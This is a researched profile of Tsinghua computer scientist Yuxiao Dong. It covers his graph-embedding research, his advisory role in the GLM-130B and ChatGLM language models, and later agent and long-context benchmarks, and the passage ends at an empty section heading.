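# Yuxiao Dong: from graph learning to the GLM language models

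## Career and graph research before GLM

Yuxiao Dong (东昱晓) is a computer scientist and associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He co-led GLM-130B, a 130-billion-parameter language model released in 2022, with Tang Jie, and is credited as an adviser on the later GLM-5. His earlier research was on graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by edges, such as researchers joined by the papers they wrote together.

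Dong works in the Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG) of Tsinghua's computer science department. Tang Jie, a professor in the same group, is his most frequent senior co-author. Zhipu AI (Zhipu), also known as Z.ai, is the Beijing company that grew out of KEG and develops the GLM models with Tsinghua. KEG's GitHub page, THUKEG, carries the names of both the group and the company and lists graph software alongside the language models.

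GLM stands for General Language Model, the name of a 2021 training method based on filling in blanks and later of a family of models. Graph representation learning turns the nodes of a network into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that preserve which nodes are connected. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from raw data before anyone adapts it to a task. A context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries tasks, and the training adjusts it towards attempts that earned a higher reward. One complete attempt is called a rollout.

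### Posts and prizes

Dong received his doctorate in computer science from the University of Notre Dame in 2017, according to Tsinghua University's faculty page. By August of that year he was publishing from Microsoft Research in Redmond. His own page lists interns he supervised there in the summers of 2017, 2019 and 2020. He then worked at Meta AI before moving to Tsinghua.

Neither page gives the year he moved to Tsinghua, but it was between the second half of 2020 and the spring of 2022, and 2021 is the best guess. His last listed interns in Redmond were there in the summer of 2020, and his first listed students at Tsinghua began in 2021. He also gave an invited talk to Tsinghua's computer science department in 2021, which suggests that he had not yet joined for part of that year. A May 2022 paper gives his Tsinghua address.

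Dong had been collaborating with Tang's group for at least three years before he joined it. In the summer of 2017 Jiezhong Qiu, then a first-year doctoral student at Tsinghua, was Dong's intern at Microsoft, and by October the two had written a paper with Tang. Joint papers on graph methods followed in 2019 and 2020.

The two pages differ on the 2017 doctoral dissertation award from SIGKDD, the data mining section of the Association for Computing Machinery. The faculty page lists the award, while Dong's page lists an honorable mention. This report uses "honorable mention" because it is more modest and more specific. Both pages list SIGKDD's Rising Star Award for 2022. The faculty page adds an early-career spotlight at the IJCAI conference in 2022 and a best student paper award at ECML-PKDD in 2023. Tsinghua's students voted him one of their ten favourite teachers in 2024.

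### metapath2vec and NetMF

Much of Dong's early work builds on DeepWalk, a 2014 method by Bryan Perozzi, Rami Al-Rfou and Steven Skiena. DeepWalk takes many random walks through a network and treats each walk as a sentence and each node as a word. It then runs skip-gram, a language-processing algorithm that adjusts each word's vector to predict the words nearby. Nodes that often appear close together on walks end up with similar vectors.

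In a network with several kinds of node, an unrestricted random walk drifts towards the most common kind. *metapath2vec* (Dong, Chawla and Swami, 2017) makes the walk follow a fixed pattern of node types, called a meta-path. Under author–paper–author, the walk moves from an author to one of that author's papers, chosen at random, and then to another author of the paper. Author–paper–venue–paper–author links people who publish in the same venue. Each pattern starts and ends on the same type, so the walk can repeat it indefinitely. A variant, metapath2vec++, also changes the prediction step so that nodes are compared only with others of the same type. In a search for the neighbours of PKDD, a data mining conference, DeepWalk and plain metapath2vec both returned people, while metapath2vec++ returned five data mining venues. Dong and colleagues reported relative gains over other methods of 35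 to 319% in classifying nodes, depending mostly on the method compared, and 13 to 16% in clustering them. Dong did this work as a doctoral student at Notre Dame. Tang was not a co-author, but Dong and colleagues used computer science data from AMiner, the academic search system that Tang had introduced in 2008.

Someone still has to choose the meta-paths by hand, and it was unclear in 2017 why walks plus skip-gram worked at all. Qiu, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Network Embedding as Matrix Factorization*, answered the second question for DeepWalk and three of its relatives. They started from a result by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg about skip-gram with negative sampling, a form of training that contrasts each real pair of neighbouring words with *b* random ones. Levy and Goldberg had shown that this procedure implicitly factorises a matrix: it looks for short vectors whose products reproduce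 the matrix's entries. Each entry compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. In DeepWalk the "words" come from random walks, so probability theory can supply the counts. As walks grow longer, the share of steps that start at node *w* and reach node *c* exactly *r* steps later settles to a value that depends only on the graph. Qiu and colleagues added up those values for every distance within the window, divided by the chance rate, and arrived at

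M = vol(G) / (bT) × (P + P² + … + Pᵀ) × D⁻¹

DeepWalk implicitly factorises log M, where the logarithm is applied to each entry separately. In the formula, T is the window size, the largest number of steps at which two nodes still count as neighbours, and Pᵀ is P raised to the power T. D is the diagonal matrix of node degrees, where a node's degree is its number of edges, and vol(G) is the sum of all degrees. P contains the probabilities of moving between nodes in one random step, and P² contains the probabilities for two steps.

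A path of four nodes, A–B–C–D, shows the arithmetic. The degrees are 1, 2, 2 and 1, so vol(G) is 6. With a window of 2 and one negative sample, the factor in front is 6 / (1 × 2) = 3. From A, one step always leads to B. Two steps lead back to A half the time and on to C half the time. The sums for A's row are therefore 0.5 for A itself, 1 for B, 0.5 for C and 0 for D. Dividing each by the degree of the node reached and multiplying by 3 gives 1.5, 1.5, 0.75 and 0. The other rows follow in the same way:

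| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 1.5 |
| D | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

An entry above 1 means that two nodes appear together on walks more often than expected by chance. A and C do appear together, but their entry is below 1 because C has two edges and appears often anyway. A and D are never within two steps of each other, so their entry is 0, and its logarithm is minus infinity.

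Qiu and colleagues turned the formula into a method, NetMF, which skips the walks. It computes M directly, raises every entry below 1 to 1 so that its logarithm is 0, and factorises the result with singular value decomposition. On the four-node path, the entry for B and C is 0.75, so it becomes 0 after the logarithm even though an edge joins the two nodes. With two numbers per node, NetMF puts A at about (0.68, 0), B at (0.48, 0), C at (0, 0.48) and D at (0, 0.68), up to rotation, which separates A and B from C and D. The proof does not cover this graph because it assumes a network that is not bipartite, and every step on the path crosses between the set A, C and the set B, D. Long-run frequencies on a path still settle to the same values.

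The formula also clarified how existing methods were related. LINE, which had seemed to be a competing method, is equivalent to DeepWalk with a window size of 1. PTE factorises several such matrices jointly, and node2vec also has a closed form, though calculating it takes a lot of computation.

When few nodes had labels, NetMF, which computes the matrix, classified nodes more accurately than DeepWalk, which samples it. With 10% of the nodes labelled in a network of bloggers, NetMF scored 38.4 on micro-F1, a measure of classification accuracy, against DeepWalk's 29.3. On a protein network it scored 18.2 against 12.1. But with a window of 1, NetMF did worse than LINE on a network of Flickr users. It also needs a table with a row and a column for every node, which becomes unmanageable on large networks. Qiu, Dong, Tang and others published a sparse version, NetSMF, in 2019 to address this. Dong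 is second of the six authors on the 2017 paper, after his intern, and Tang is last.

### Heterogeneous Graph Transformer

By 2020 interest had shifted to graph neural networks, which compute a node's vector layer by layer from the vectors of its neighbours. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous Graph Transformer*, used one to remove the need for hand-picked meta-paths. Their model borrows attention from the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, to weight each node's neighbours by relevance before averaging what they pass on. The weights depend on the type of the neighbour, the type of the edge and the type of the node itself. Each type has its own matrix, so "first author of" and "second author of" share the matrices for authors and papers and differ only in the matrix for the edge. Stacking layers carries information along longer chains of types, and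 the model learns during training which chains matter. The model also encodes the gap in years between two nodes, and it is trained on samples with similar numbers of nodes of each type. Hu and colleagues ran it on the Open Academic Graph, with 179 million nodes and 2.2 billion edges, and reported gains of 9 to 21% over earlier networks. Individual results were more uneven. In predicting where a computer science paper appeared, the ranking score rose from 0.449 for the best rival to 0.473, but the spread between runs was larger than that difference. The model also still relied on meta-paths indirectly, because the starting vectors for venues, fields and institutions came from metapath2vec. The first author, Ziniu Hu of the University of California, Los Angeles, was Dong's intern at Microsoft in 2019. Dong is the second of four authors, none of them from Tsinghua.

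### GraphMAE

Graph researchers borrowed both the Transformer and pre-training on unlabelled data from language research, but they lagged behind in pre-training. The leading approach, contrastive learning, makes two altered copies of a graph and trains a network to give the same node similar vectors in both copies and different nodes different vectors. The alterations have to be chosen carefully, and those that suit one graph may fail on another. Language models such as BERT used a simpler method, in which some words are hidden and the network learns to restore them. In *GraphMAE*, Hou, Dong and colleagues (2022) aimed to make this method work on graphs.

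GraphMAE replaces the features of a random set of nodes, often half of them, with a learned placeholder. If the nodes are papers, for example, the features might be the words they contain. The edges stay visible. An encoder, which is a graph neural network, turns the altered graph into vectors. The method then also blanks the vectors of the selected nodes, and a small decoder has to rebuild their original features from the neighbours alone. After training, the method discards the decoder and uses the encoder to produce the embeddings.

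The method of scoring the rebuilt features mattered most. Earlier systems used squared error, which is sensitive to the length of the vectors and can shrink almost to zero before the network has learned anything useful. Hou and colleagues instead compared the vectors' directions, using an error for each node of (1 − cos)^γ, where cos is the cosine of the angle between the true and rebuilt features and γ is at least 1. With γ = 2, an error of 0.9 becomes 0.81 while an error of 0.1 becomes 0.01, so training concentrates on the hard nodes. Going back to squared error lowered accuracy on PubMed, a network of medical papers, from 81.1% to 73.1%. Leaving out the first masking lowered it by 3.2 points, and leaving out the second lowered it by 1.1.

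The tests covered 21 public datasets. On Cora, a small citation network, GraphMAE reached 84.2%, against 84.0% for the best contrastive method and 71.5% for an early graph autoencoder. It led the other self-supervised methods on five of seven tasks that classify whole graphs. Pre-trained on 2 million molecules, it averaged 73.8 in predicting chemical properties, against 73.4 for the best rival and 67.0 with no pre-training. The margins over contrastive learning are small, often within the spread between runs, but the results support the conclusion that GraphMAE, a much simpler method, had caught up. Labels could still make a large difference. On a protein dataset, a network trained with them scored 97.3, while GraphMAE scored 74.5.

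GraphMAE, like GLM, learns by restoring hidden parts of its input, but the two do so differently. In *从千亿模型 GLM-130B到ChatGLM的一点尝试*, a slide deck of May 2023, Dong described GLM's training as two kinds of blank filling, in which either 15% of a text is hidden in the middle or the last 50 to 100% is hidden. Because text has an order and a fixed vocabulary, GLM fills each blank token by token, and it later generates answers the same way. Graph nodes have no order and their features are often continuous numbers, so GraphMAE restores all the hidden features at once, then discards the part of the model that restored them. Some of BERT's techniques did not carry over to graphs either. BERT leaves a few of the words selected for masking unchanged to reduce the difference between training and use. On graphs, this made the embeddings worse, while substituting random features could help.

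GraphMAE's first author, Zhenyu Hou, began his doctorate in 2021 and is listed on Dong's page as his student. He later worked on reinforcement learning for language models. Dong is the fourth of seven authors and a corresponding author with Tang. The second author, Xiao Liu, was also one of GLM-130B's two lead authors. The main training run for GLM-130B began in the same month that GraphMAE appeared, so graph research at KEG overlapped with the work on language models.

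### CogDL and deployment

Researchers had been testing graph learning methods on the same dataset with different splits into training and test nodes, so published scores often were not comparable. *CogDL* (Cen, Hou and colleagues, 2021) presented a library that standardises the training loop. A user picks a model, a dataset, a way of training and a way of loading the data, and one trainer runs any combination. The library also stores the settings behind its results, for more than 60 models on more than 40 datasets. In one table, Cen and colleagues marked ten of twelve methods for classifying papers in citation networks as reproducible and the other two as partly reproducible.

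They reported speedups of up to two times over the two main alternatives, PyTorch Geometric and the Deep Graph Library, on a basic graph network. The larger gains were over the Deep Graph Library, while the gains over PyTorch Geometric ranged from zero to about 25 percent. The advantage was clearer on a network with attention, because PyTorch Geometric ran out of memory on two of the three datasets even with a 24-gigabyte card.

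CogDL also retested NetMF and ranked it first of nine methods across five networks. On the blogger network, NetMF's lead over DeepWalk was smaller than before, at 42.5 against 40.5, with half the nodes labelled instead of a tenth. On a citation network, DeepWalk scored slightly higher than NetMF, at 57.5 against 56.7, even though only 5% of the nodes were labelled.

Dong is eleventh of eighteen authors on CogDL, and Tang is last and the only corresponding author, which makes it the least attributable to Dong of the five projects. The list also includes Aohan Zeng, later the first author of GLM-130B, and Peng Zhang of Zhipu, which appears under its registered name, Beijing Knowledge Atlas Technology.

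According to Dong's page, Facebook, Instagram, Microsoft, Tencent Games and Alibaba have used some of his graph methods, but the page does not specify which company used which method. Tsinghua University's page also lists AMiner, and details of that use are public. Cen and colleagues combined the text of 4.8 million computer science papers in AMiner with embeddings of the citation network, which they produced using ProNE, a 2019 method by Dong, Tang and others. Recall, the share of correct subject tags that the system found, rose by 12.8%.

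## Dong's role in GLM-130B, ChatGLM and later GLM models

*GLM* (Du, Qian and colleagues, 2021) proposed a new way of training language models and gave the GLM models their name. Its seven authors include Tang, who is listed last, and Jiezhong Qiu, Dong's intern in 2017, but Dong did not take part. His involvement began with the much larger model that KEG built on the method.

### Blank filling

GPT-style models process text from left to right and predict the next word. This suits them to generating text, but they cannot use the words that come after a word when processing it. BERT uses the words on both sides, but it predicts each hidden word separately and cannot easily generate a passage. GLM processes the text it is given in both directions and generates new text from left to right.

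Take the sentence "The team trained a large model in Beijing." Training hides three words behind a single marker, leaving "The team trained ____ in Beijing." The model reads all the visible words, including those after the blank, and then writes the missing ones in order. The probability it gives to the right answer is a product:

p(a | visible text) × p(large | visible text, a) × p(model | visible text, a large) × p(end | visible text, a large model)

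Training adjusts the model to raise the logarithm of this product. Every missing word has two position numbers, one for the blank's position in the sentence, which is 4 here, and one for the word's place within the blank. A blank takes up one position no matter how many words are missing, so the model isn't given that number and has to learn when to stop. If a text has several blanks, the model fills them in random order.

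The same procedure can classify text. To judge whether a sentence is positive, Du and colleagues added "It's really ____" and compared the probabilities of "good" and "bad" in the blank. If these were 0.06 and 0.02, the probability that the sentence is positive would be 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02), or 75%.

On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, GLM averaged 77.0, against 72.0 for a BERT model of the same size trained on the same text. Training GLM to fill long blanks as well as short ones, so that it also learned to write passages, lowered its average to 75.7, still above BERT's.

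### Training GLM-130B

*GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) traces the project to a brainstorming meeting at KEG in December 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), was closed and worked mainly in English. The group wanted a model of similar scale in Chinese and English that anyone could download.

The first attempts, in January 2022, ran into random hardware failures and software bugs, which PACMAN, a parallel-computing group at Tsinghua, helped fix. In March the team was still short of computing power and was testing its code on four makes of chip, three of them Chinese. One trial in April failed after a week because different parts of the system loaded the data in different orders, which paired inputs with the wrong answers.

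On 26 April Zhipu agreed to sponsor 96 servers with a total of 768 Nvidia A100 cards. Training ran from 6 May to 3 July and covered 400 billion tokens, about half in each language. Blank filling accounted for 95% of the tokens. In 70% of those sequences the blank covered the end of the text, so most of the training resembled GPT's task. The other 5% came from 74 datasets of instructions with answers.

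In *ChatGLM*, the slides for a Chinese-language talk from July 2023, Dong thanked a supercomputing centre in Jinan for GLM-130B's computing and Zhipu for ChatGLM's. Zhipu may have paid for machines in Jinan, but neither account describes such an arrangement.

The hardest problem was unstable training. The loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the hidden text, should fall fairly steadily, but it kept jumping, and some jumps ended the run. One cause was 16-bit numbers, which save memory but cannot exceed 65,504. Some scores inside the attention mechanism grew past that limit, so the team calculated that step with 32-bit numbers.

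Another cause was the embedding layer, the table that turns each token into a vector. A gradient tells the training how far and in which direction to adjust each parameter. Early in training, the embedding layer's gradients were often orders of magnitude larger than those of other layers, and a spike in the gradients usually preceded a collapse by a few steps. The team could not freeze the layer, because the model had to learn its vocabulary. Instead it replaced each embedding e with

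e′ = α × e + (1 − α) × stop(e)

where stop(e) has the same value as e but the training treats it as a constant. With α = 0.1, an entry of 2 becomes 0.2 + 1.8, which is still 2, so the model's output does not change. Only the first term passes a gradient back, so a gradient of 50 becomes 5.

Shrinking the gradient removed most of the spikes. The final run still diverged three times, late in training, and shrinking the gradient even more helped it recover. The technique came from CogView, an earlier image generator by Ming Ding, Tang and others. Meta's team had dealt with similar collapses in OPT-175B by skipping data and changing the learning rate by hand. The evidence that gradient shrinking works comes from test runs and one full run, without a theory to explain it.

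### Memory and performance

The team chose 130 billion parameters so that the model would fit on one server with eight 40 GB cards, which hold 320 GB in total. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, the model needs 260 GB, while a model of GPT-3's size would need 350 GB.

Storing each parameter in 4 bits cuts the memory requirement to 65 GB, which fits on four consumer graphics cards with 24 GB each (96 GB in total) or eight with 11 GB each (88 GB). Zeng and colleagues report 70 GB, probably because they compressed most but not all of the weights.

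Four bits can represent only 16 values, so compression rounds the weights heavily, but it did little harm to GLM-130B. Accuracy stayed at 44.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and fell from 80.2% to 79.5% on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. According to the paper, GLM-130B's weights lie in a narrow range, so the 16 values can be closely spaced. In his July 2023 slides, Dong attributed the narrow range to GLM's training objective. He compared GLM-130B with BLOOM, an open model of similar size that 4-bit compression damaged, but BLOOM also differed in its data and number format, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

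GLM-130B was slightly better than the original GPT-3 on most of the published comparisons:

| Test | GLM-130B | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five examples given | 44.8 | 43.9 |
| LAMBADA, no examples | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| BIG-bench-lite, no examples | 13.3 | 4.4 |
| BIG-bench-lite, three examples | 15.1 | 13.2 |

GLM-130B's large lead over GPT-3 on BIG-bench-lite, a set of 24 varied tasks, mostly disappeared when both models were given examples. Zeng and colleagues suggested that their instruction data had prepared GLM-130B for questions without worked examples because the data contained none. GLM-130B also performed about as well as GPT-3 in Stanford's independent HELM evaluation of November 2022. GPT-3 was two years old by then, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month.

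### The case for open release

GLM-130B's small memory requirements were part of an argument about access to large models. Dong wrote the paper's main text with Xiao Liu and Tang, and in it they call it critically valuable to share both a model of this scale and its training process with everyone. The fullest version of the argument is in an appendix by the students Liu, Aohan Zeng and Zhengxiao Du, and a shorter version is in the ethics statement.

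The paper argues that only governments and large companies can afford to train such models, and that nothing guarantees they will use them harmlessly. Outsiders who can only query a closed model cannot examine its internal workings. With the weights, they can study bias and other flaws, and develop ways to detect machine-written text. The appendix adds that small companies could adapt the model to their own data instead of paying for access.

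Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that some people favour restricting access because open weights could also help people commit fraud, spread political propaganda and harass individuals. They answer that wider access leads to better defences, but this is incomplete because the paper contains no evidence that defenders would gain more than attackers. The untrustworthiness of large organisations is a reason for outside scrutiny, but researchers could examine the models under controlled access, without the weights being released to everyone.

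About 1,000 organisations in 70 countries asked to use GLM-130B for research, according to *The GLM LLMs*, Dong's slides for a talk at the IJCAI conference in August 2023. The group then kept its strongest chat models closed. In a 2024 talk, *The ChatGLM's Road to AGI*, Tang listed ChatGLM-130B and GLM-4 as not open-source but available through an API (an interface for querying a model online), while smaller models were free to download. The larger GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 later had open weights.

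### ChatGLM and the gap with GPT-4

GLM-130B could continue a text, but the group had not yet trained it to hold a conversation. ChatGPT prompted them to do so, according to *ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024). They fine-tuned the model on example exchanges, most of which the developers wrote, and began experimenting with reinforcement learning from human ratings. ChatGLM-130B went online on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4. That day the group also released ChatGLM-6B, a 6.2-billion-parameter model that could run on a home computer's graphics card. The smaller model drew far more attention than they had expected.

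New versions followed every few months:

| Test | ChatGLM-6B (March 2023) | ChatGLM2-6B (June 2023) | ChatGLM3-6B (October 2023) | GLM-4-9B (June 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25.2 | 45.2 | 61.4 | 74.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.5 | 25.9 | 72.3 | 84.0 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 23.7 | 51.7 | 69.0 | 77.1 |

MMLU and C-Eval offer four answers per question, so guessing would score about 25%, and the first model did no better. The last model is about 50% larger and was trained on ten times as many tokens, so the gains did not come from better methods alone.

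The full GLM-4 came out in January 2024 and could handle 128,000 tokens of context. Its May 2024 version scored 83.3 on MMLU, against 86.4 for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The GLM models have kept their name but dropped much of the original method. In describing GLM-4.5's training, its developers mention filling in missing middle sections only for computer code.

In slides for both of his summer 2023 talks, Dong acknowledged that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had shown "our" research on large models to be a generation behind, meaning Chinese research, or at least his group's. He wrote that sentence in Chinese even in his mostly English slides for IJCAI. He described OpenAI's progress as three steps: a base model of about 100 billion parameters, training on instructions, and training on human feedback. He compared them to reading books, going to school and joining society. KEG finished its own base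 model two years after GPT-3.

In July 2023 Dong also argued that scale itself produced new abilities. He compared this to the growth of primate brains, though he said he was no expert on the subject, and showed arithmetic problems that GLM-130B got right and the 10-billion-parameter GLM-10B got wrong. In a 2024 paper, Du, Zeng, Dong and Tang revised this view, linking new abilities to training loss instead of size. They trained models of three sizes, and all of them scored no better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K until their training loss fell to about 2.2. Scores then rose, and models of different sizes performed about equally well at the same loss. Size helps a model reach a low loss, but a smaller model can also reach it with enough training.

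That fits another view in the talks, that most large models were undertrained. Dong listed three directions for future work: making better use of the examples in a prompt, letting models interact with users and with environments such as the web, and having models improve themselves. His later research on agents and reinforcement learning mostly follows the second direction.

### Author credits

The GLM papers describe Dong's role in different ways. *GLM-4.5* (2025) and *GLM-5* (2026), reports by large teams at Zhipu and Tsinghua, list contributors in groups, with technical leads and advisers last.

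| Paper | Dong | Tang | Others in leading roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, 2021 | Not an author | Last author, joint corresponding author | Du and Yujie Qian, joint first authors |
| GLM-130B, first page | Team lead | Team lead, corresponding author | Zeng and Liu, lead authors |
| GLM-130B, Appendix E | One of six technical advisers, co-writer of the main text | Project leader, technical adviser, co-writer of the main text | Zeng and Liu, student leaders |
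| ChatGLM, 2024 | In an alphabetical list | In an alphabetical list | No roles given |
| *GLM-4.5* | Second of eight advisers | First adviser | Four technical leads, including Zeng and Zhenyu Hou |
| *GLM-5* | Second of six advisers | First adviser | Seven technical leads, including Zeng, Hou and Du |

The first page of the GLM-130B paper supports the claim that Dong and Tang led the team together, but the more detailed Appendix E lists Tang alone as project leader. The appendix credits Zeng with 13 of 18 technical tasks, which range from processing data to building the demonstration website, and credits neither Dong nor Tang with any. The only specific task credited to Dong is writing the main text. Most likely, Tang ran the project, Dong was a senior adviser who helped direct and present it, and students did most of the engineering with help from other groups.

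Such labels cannot show who had which idea. An adviser who settled a crucial design question would receive the same credit as one who attended occasional meetings. The two later reports do not list advisers alphabetically, so Dong's place directly after Tang may reflect seniority or the size of his contribution, but the reports do not explain the order.

The lists are better evidence of his influence through students. Hou, a technical lead on both later models, is Dong's doctoral student. Six more names among GLM-5's contributors match current or former students on Dong's page, although some are common names and could belong to other people. The page does not list Zeng and Liu, the student leaders of GLM-130B, among his students.

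### Ties to Zhipu

Zhipu helped fund the GLM-130B research, alongside China's national science foundation, and sponsored the computing. Its staff helped test the model and build a demonstration website. Zeng, Liu and Du did part of the work as interns at the company, and three of the paper's 18 authors gave Zhipu as an affiliation. People also moved from the university to the company, including Yifan An, who worked with Dong as an undergraduate and joined Zhipu in 2024.

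Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut* (2026) identifies Tang as Zhipu's founder and chief scientist. Before the listing, Chang and Li reported in *Zhipu AI becomes first of China's 'AI Six' to pursue IPO* (2025) that he directly owned 7.4% of the company and that he and his allies controlled about 37% of the votes. He ended his 2024 talk on ChatGLM with a recruitment notice for Zhipu.

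No comparable record shows Dong holding a post at Zhipu. He gave only Tsinghua as his affiliation on the GLM-130B paper. His own page lists no post at Zhipu, though it describes his recent research as having been "transferred into several open-sourced LLMs and products". Tech Buzz China's *DONG Yuxiao (董昱潇)* (2026) lists both Zhipu and Tsinghua as current organisations, but it gives no job title at Zhipu and gets two of the three characters in his Chinese name wrong. The Zhipu listing may just reflect his work on the models.

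Dong is not among the nine Zhipu directors listed in etnet's *Company Information*. The list does include Li Juanzi, who appears as Juanzi Li among the advisers on GLM-4.5 and GLM-5. Tang is not a director either, so a person can be very important to Zhipu without sitting on its board. Whether Dong owns shares is unknown, since a small holding would not appear in a list of major shareholders. On the available evidence, he is a Tsinghua academic who advises on models that Zhipu develops and sells, with no confirmed post or stake in the company.

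## Agent benchmarks, long-context training and human feedback

In 2023 and 2024 Dong co-authored papers on measuring what language models can do and improving them after pre-training. KEG released the data and code for most of the papers on GitHub.

### AgentBench

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tests language models in eight interactive environments. Most tests at the time scored a model's answers to single questions, which reveals little about whether it can finish a task with many steps. Three of the environments involve code: a Linux terminal, a database and a knowledge graph, which is a large store of linked facts. Three are games: a card game, lateral thinking puzzles and chores in a simulated house. The other two are online shopping and web browsing.

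In one terminal task, the model must find how many users have home directories outside /home. The model writes a line of reasoning and a command, the system runs the command and returns the output, and the model chooses its next step. It might print the file that lists user accounts, count the matching lines and submit the number. Only one number is right, so a program can mark the answer. Terminal problems take about eight turns each, and household ones about 35.

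Some environments are much easier than others, so a plain average would mostly reflect the easy ones. Liu and colleagues divided each model's score in an environment by the average there for all 27 models they tested, then averaged the eight results. GPT-4 completed 78% of household tasks against an average of 13%, which counts as 6.0, while its shopping score of 61.1 against an average of 30.7 counts as 2.0. Its overall score was 4.01, where 1 is the average model.

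Commercial models averaged 2.15 and open ones 0.51. The best open model, Meta's CodeLlama-34B, scored 0.96, well below GPT-3.5's 2.32. The open models had at most 70 billion parameters, and some of the commercial ones were probably larger. But size cannot fully explain the gap, because the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 scored almost the same. Many failures were basic. Across all models, 53% of database attempts ended because the model broke the required format, and 64% of household attempts ended because it chose an unavailable action.

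### AgentTuning

Training can fix mistakes like these. In *AgentTuning*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained open models on records of successful attempts at six of AgentBench's eight kinds of task. GPT-4 produced most of the records, writing out its reasoning before each action. The team kept only attempts with full marks, except in web browsing, where a score of two-thirds was enough. They obtained 1,866 usable records from 35,341 available tasks. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.96 on the six kinds of task after training on the filtered records, compared with 1.34 after training on unfiltered ones.

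They trained Llama 2 on a mixture of 20% agent records and 80% ordinary conversations between users and OpenAI's models. The table shows why they mixed the two. Its scores work like AgentBench's. The "new" tasks are six kinds that the agent records did not cover.

| Training added to Llama 2 | Familiar tasks, 7B | New tasks, 7B | Familiar tasks, 70B | New tasks, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
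| Conversations only | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Agent records only | 1.34 | 0.09 | 2.47 | 0.87 |
| Mixture | 1.96 | 0.67 | 2.55 | 1.40 |

When trained on agent records alone, the small model learned the familiar tasks but became nearly useless at new ones. Adding conversations to the training data prevented this, but the conversations also accounted for almost all of the small model's gain on new tasks. Only the 70-billion-parameter model clearly applied what it had learned from the agent records to new tasks, where its score came close to GPT-3.5's 1.49. Its average on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and conversation barely changed.

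Dong's page groups both papers with AndroidLab, a later project on agents that operate Android phones, and with newer work on reinforcement learning such as WebRL and MobileRL.

### LongBench and LongBench v2

AgentBench gave models at most 3,500 tokens of their own history, while a novel or a large program can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. *LongBench* (2023), by Yushi Bai, Xin Lv and others, was the first test of long-text understanding to cover many kinds of task in both Chinese and English. Its 21 tasks include answering questions about one or several documents, summarising and completing code. According to *MiniLongBench* (2025), LongBench has 4,750 items, averaging 6,711 words in English and 13,386 characters in Chinese. The original study tested eight models and found that scores fell significantly as texts grew longer, even for some models trained on long texts.

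By late 2024 many models accepted 128,000 tokens and could reliably find a single fact hidden in a long text. *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) contains 503 multiple-choice questions that were meant to be too hard for a simple search to answer, about texts of 8,000 to 2 million words. Some involve identifying the murderer in a detective novel, and others involve translating with a vocabulary book for Kalamang, a rare language.

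The team recruited 97 students and graduates to write questions about documents they had read or used. GPT-4o-mini and two versions of GLM-4 then tried each question, and the writer had to revise any that all three got right. Next, a human reviewer tried the question using a search tool. If the reviewer found the answer within three minutes, the question also went back for revision.

The reviewers answered 53.7% of the final questions correctly. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, scored 57.7%, GPT-4o 50.1% and Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus 44.3%. Guessing would score 25%. Reviewers could give up after 15 minutes, while the median text has 54,000 words and would take more than three hours to read, so the scores do not show that o1-preview understood the texts better than people could. With 503 questions, a four-point lead could also be chance.

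Without the texts, GPT-4o's score fell to 33.1% and GLM-4-Plus's to 27.6%, so the models did need them. But GLM-4-Plus scored higher with 32,000 tokens of relevant excerpts than with as much of the text as its 128,000-token window would hold, so it was not using the whole window well.

### LongAlign and longer context windows

Developers usually lengthen a context window by changing how the model encodes word positions and continuing pre-training on longer texts. In *LongAlign*, Bai, Lv and colleagues (2024) did this for the base version of ChatGLM3-6B, extending its window from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens with 10 billion tokens of further training. The model could then process long texts but followed instructions about them poorly.

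The team therefore collected 10,000 texts of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens from nine sources, including books, academic papers and code. They used Anthropic's Claude 2.1 to write a task and an answer for each text. They mixed these examples with ordinary short conversations so that the model being trained would keep its existing skills.

Mixing lengths wastes computing power, because processors with short texts sit idle while others finish long ones. One remedy is packing, which joins examples end to end up to the maximum length while preventing attention from crossing between them. But packing distorts the loss. Suppose one pack holds a single example and another holds three, all with answers of the same length. Averaging within each pack and then across packs gives the single example a weight of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6. Bai and colleagues rescaled the losses so that the total became

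loss = (1/M) × Σ (Lᵢ / Nᵢ)

where M is the number of examples in the batch, Lᵢ is the total loss on example i's answer and Nᵢ is the number of tokens in that answer. Each of the four examples now has a weight of 1/4.

They tested the models on LongBench-Chat, a new set of 50 questions about long texts, with GPT-4 marking the answers out of 10. ChatGLM3-6B scored 3.73 without the long examples and 6.21 with all 10,000, while its MMLU score stayed at 45.5. Packing more than halved the training time. Correcting the weights raised the score from 5.76 to 6.21. On Llama 2, the gain was smaller and sorting examples by length worked better than packing. The long examples clearly helped, but 50 questions are too few to settle which training method is best.

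In their report on ChatGLM, Zeng and colleagues list LongAlign among the techniques that help GLM-4 handle long texts. The first ChatGLM had a context window of about 2,000 tokens, ChatGLM2 and ChatGLM3 reached 32,000, and GLM-4 reached 128,000. An experimental version of GLM-4-9B accepts a million tokens, or about 2 million Chinese characters.

### Learning from human preferences

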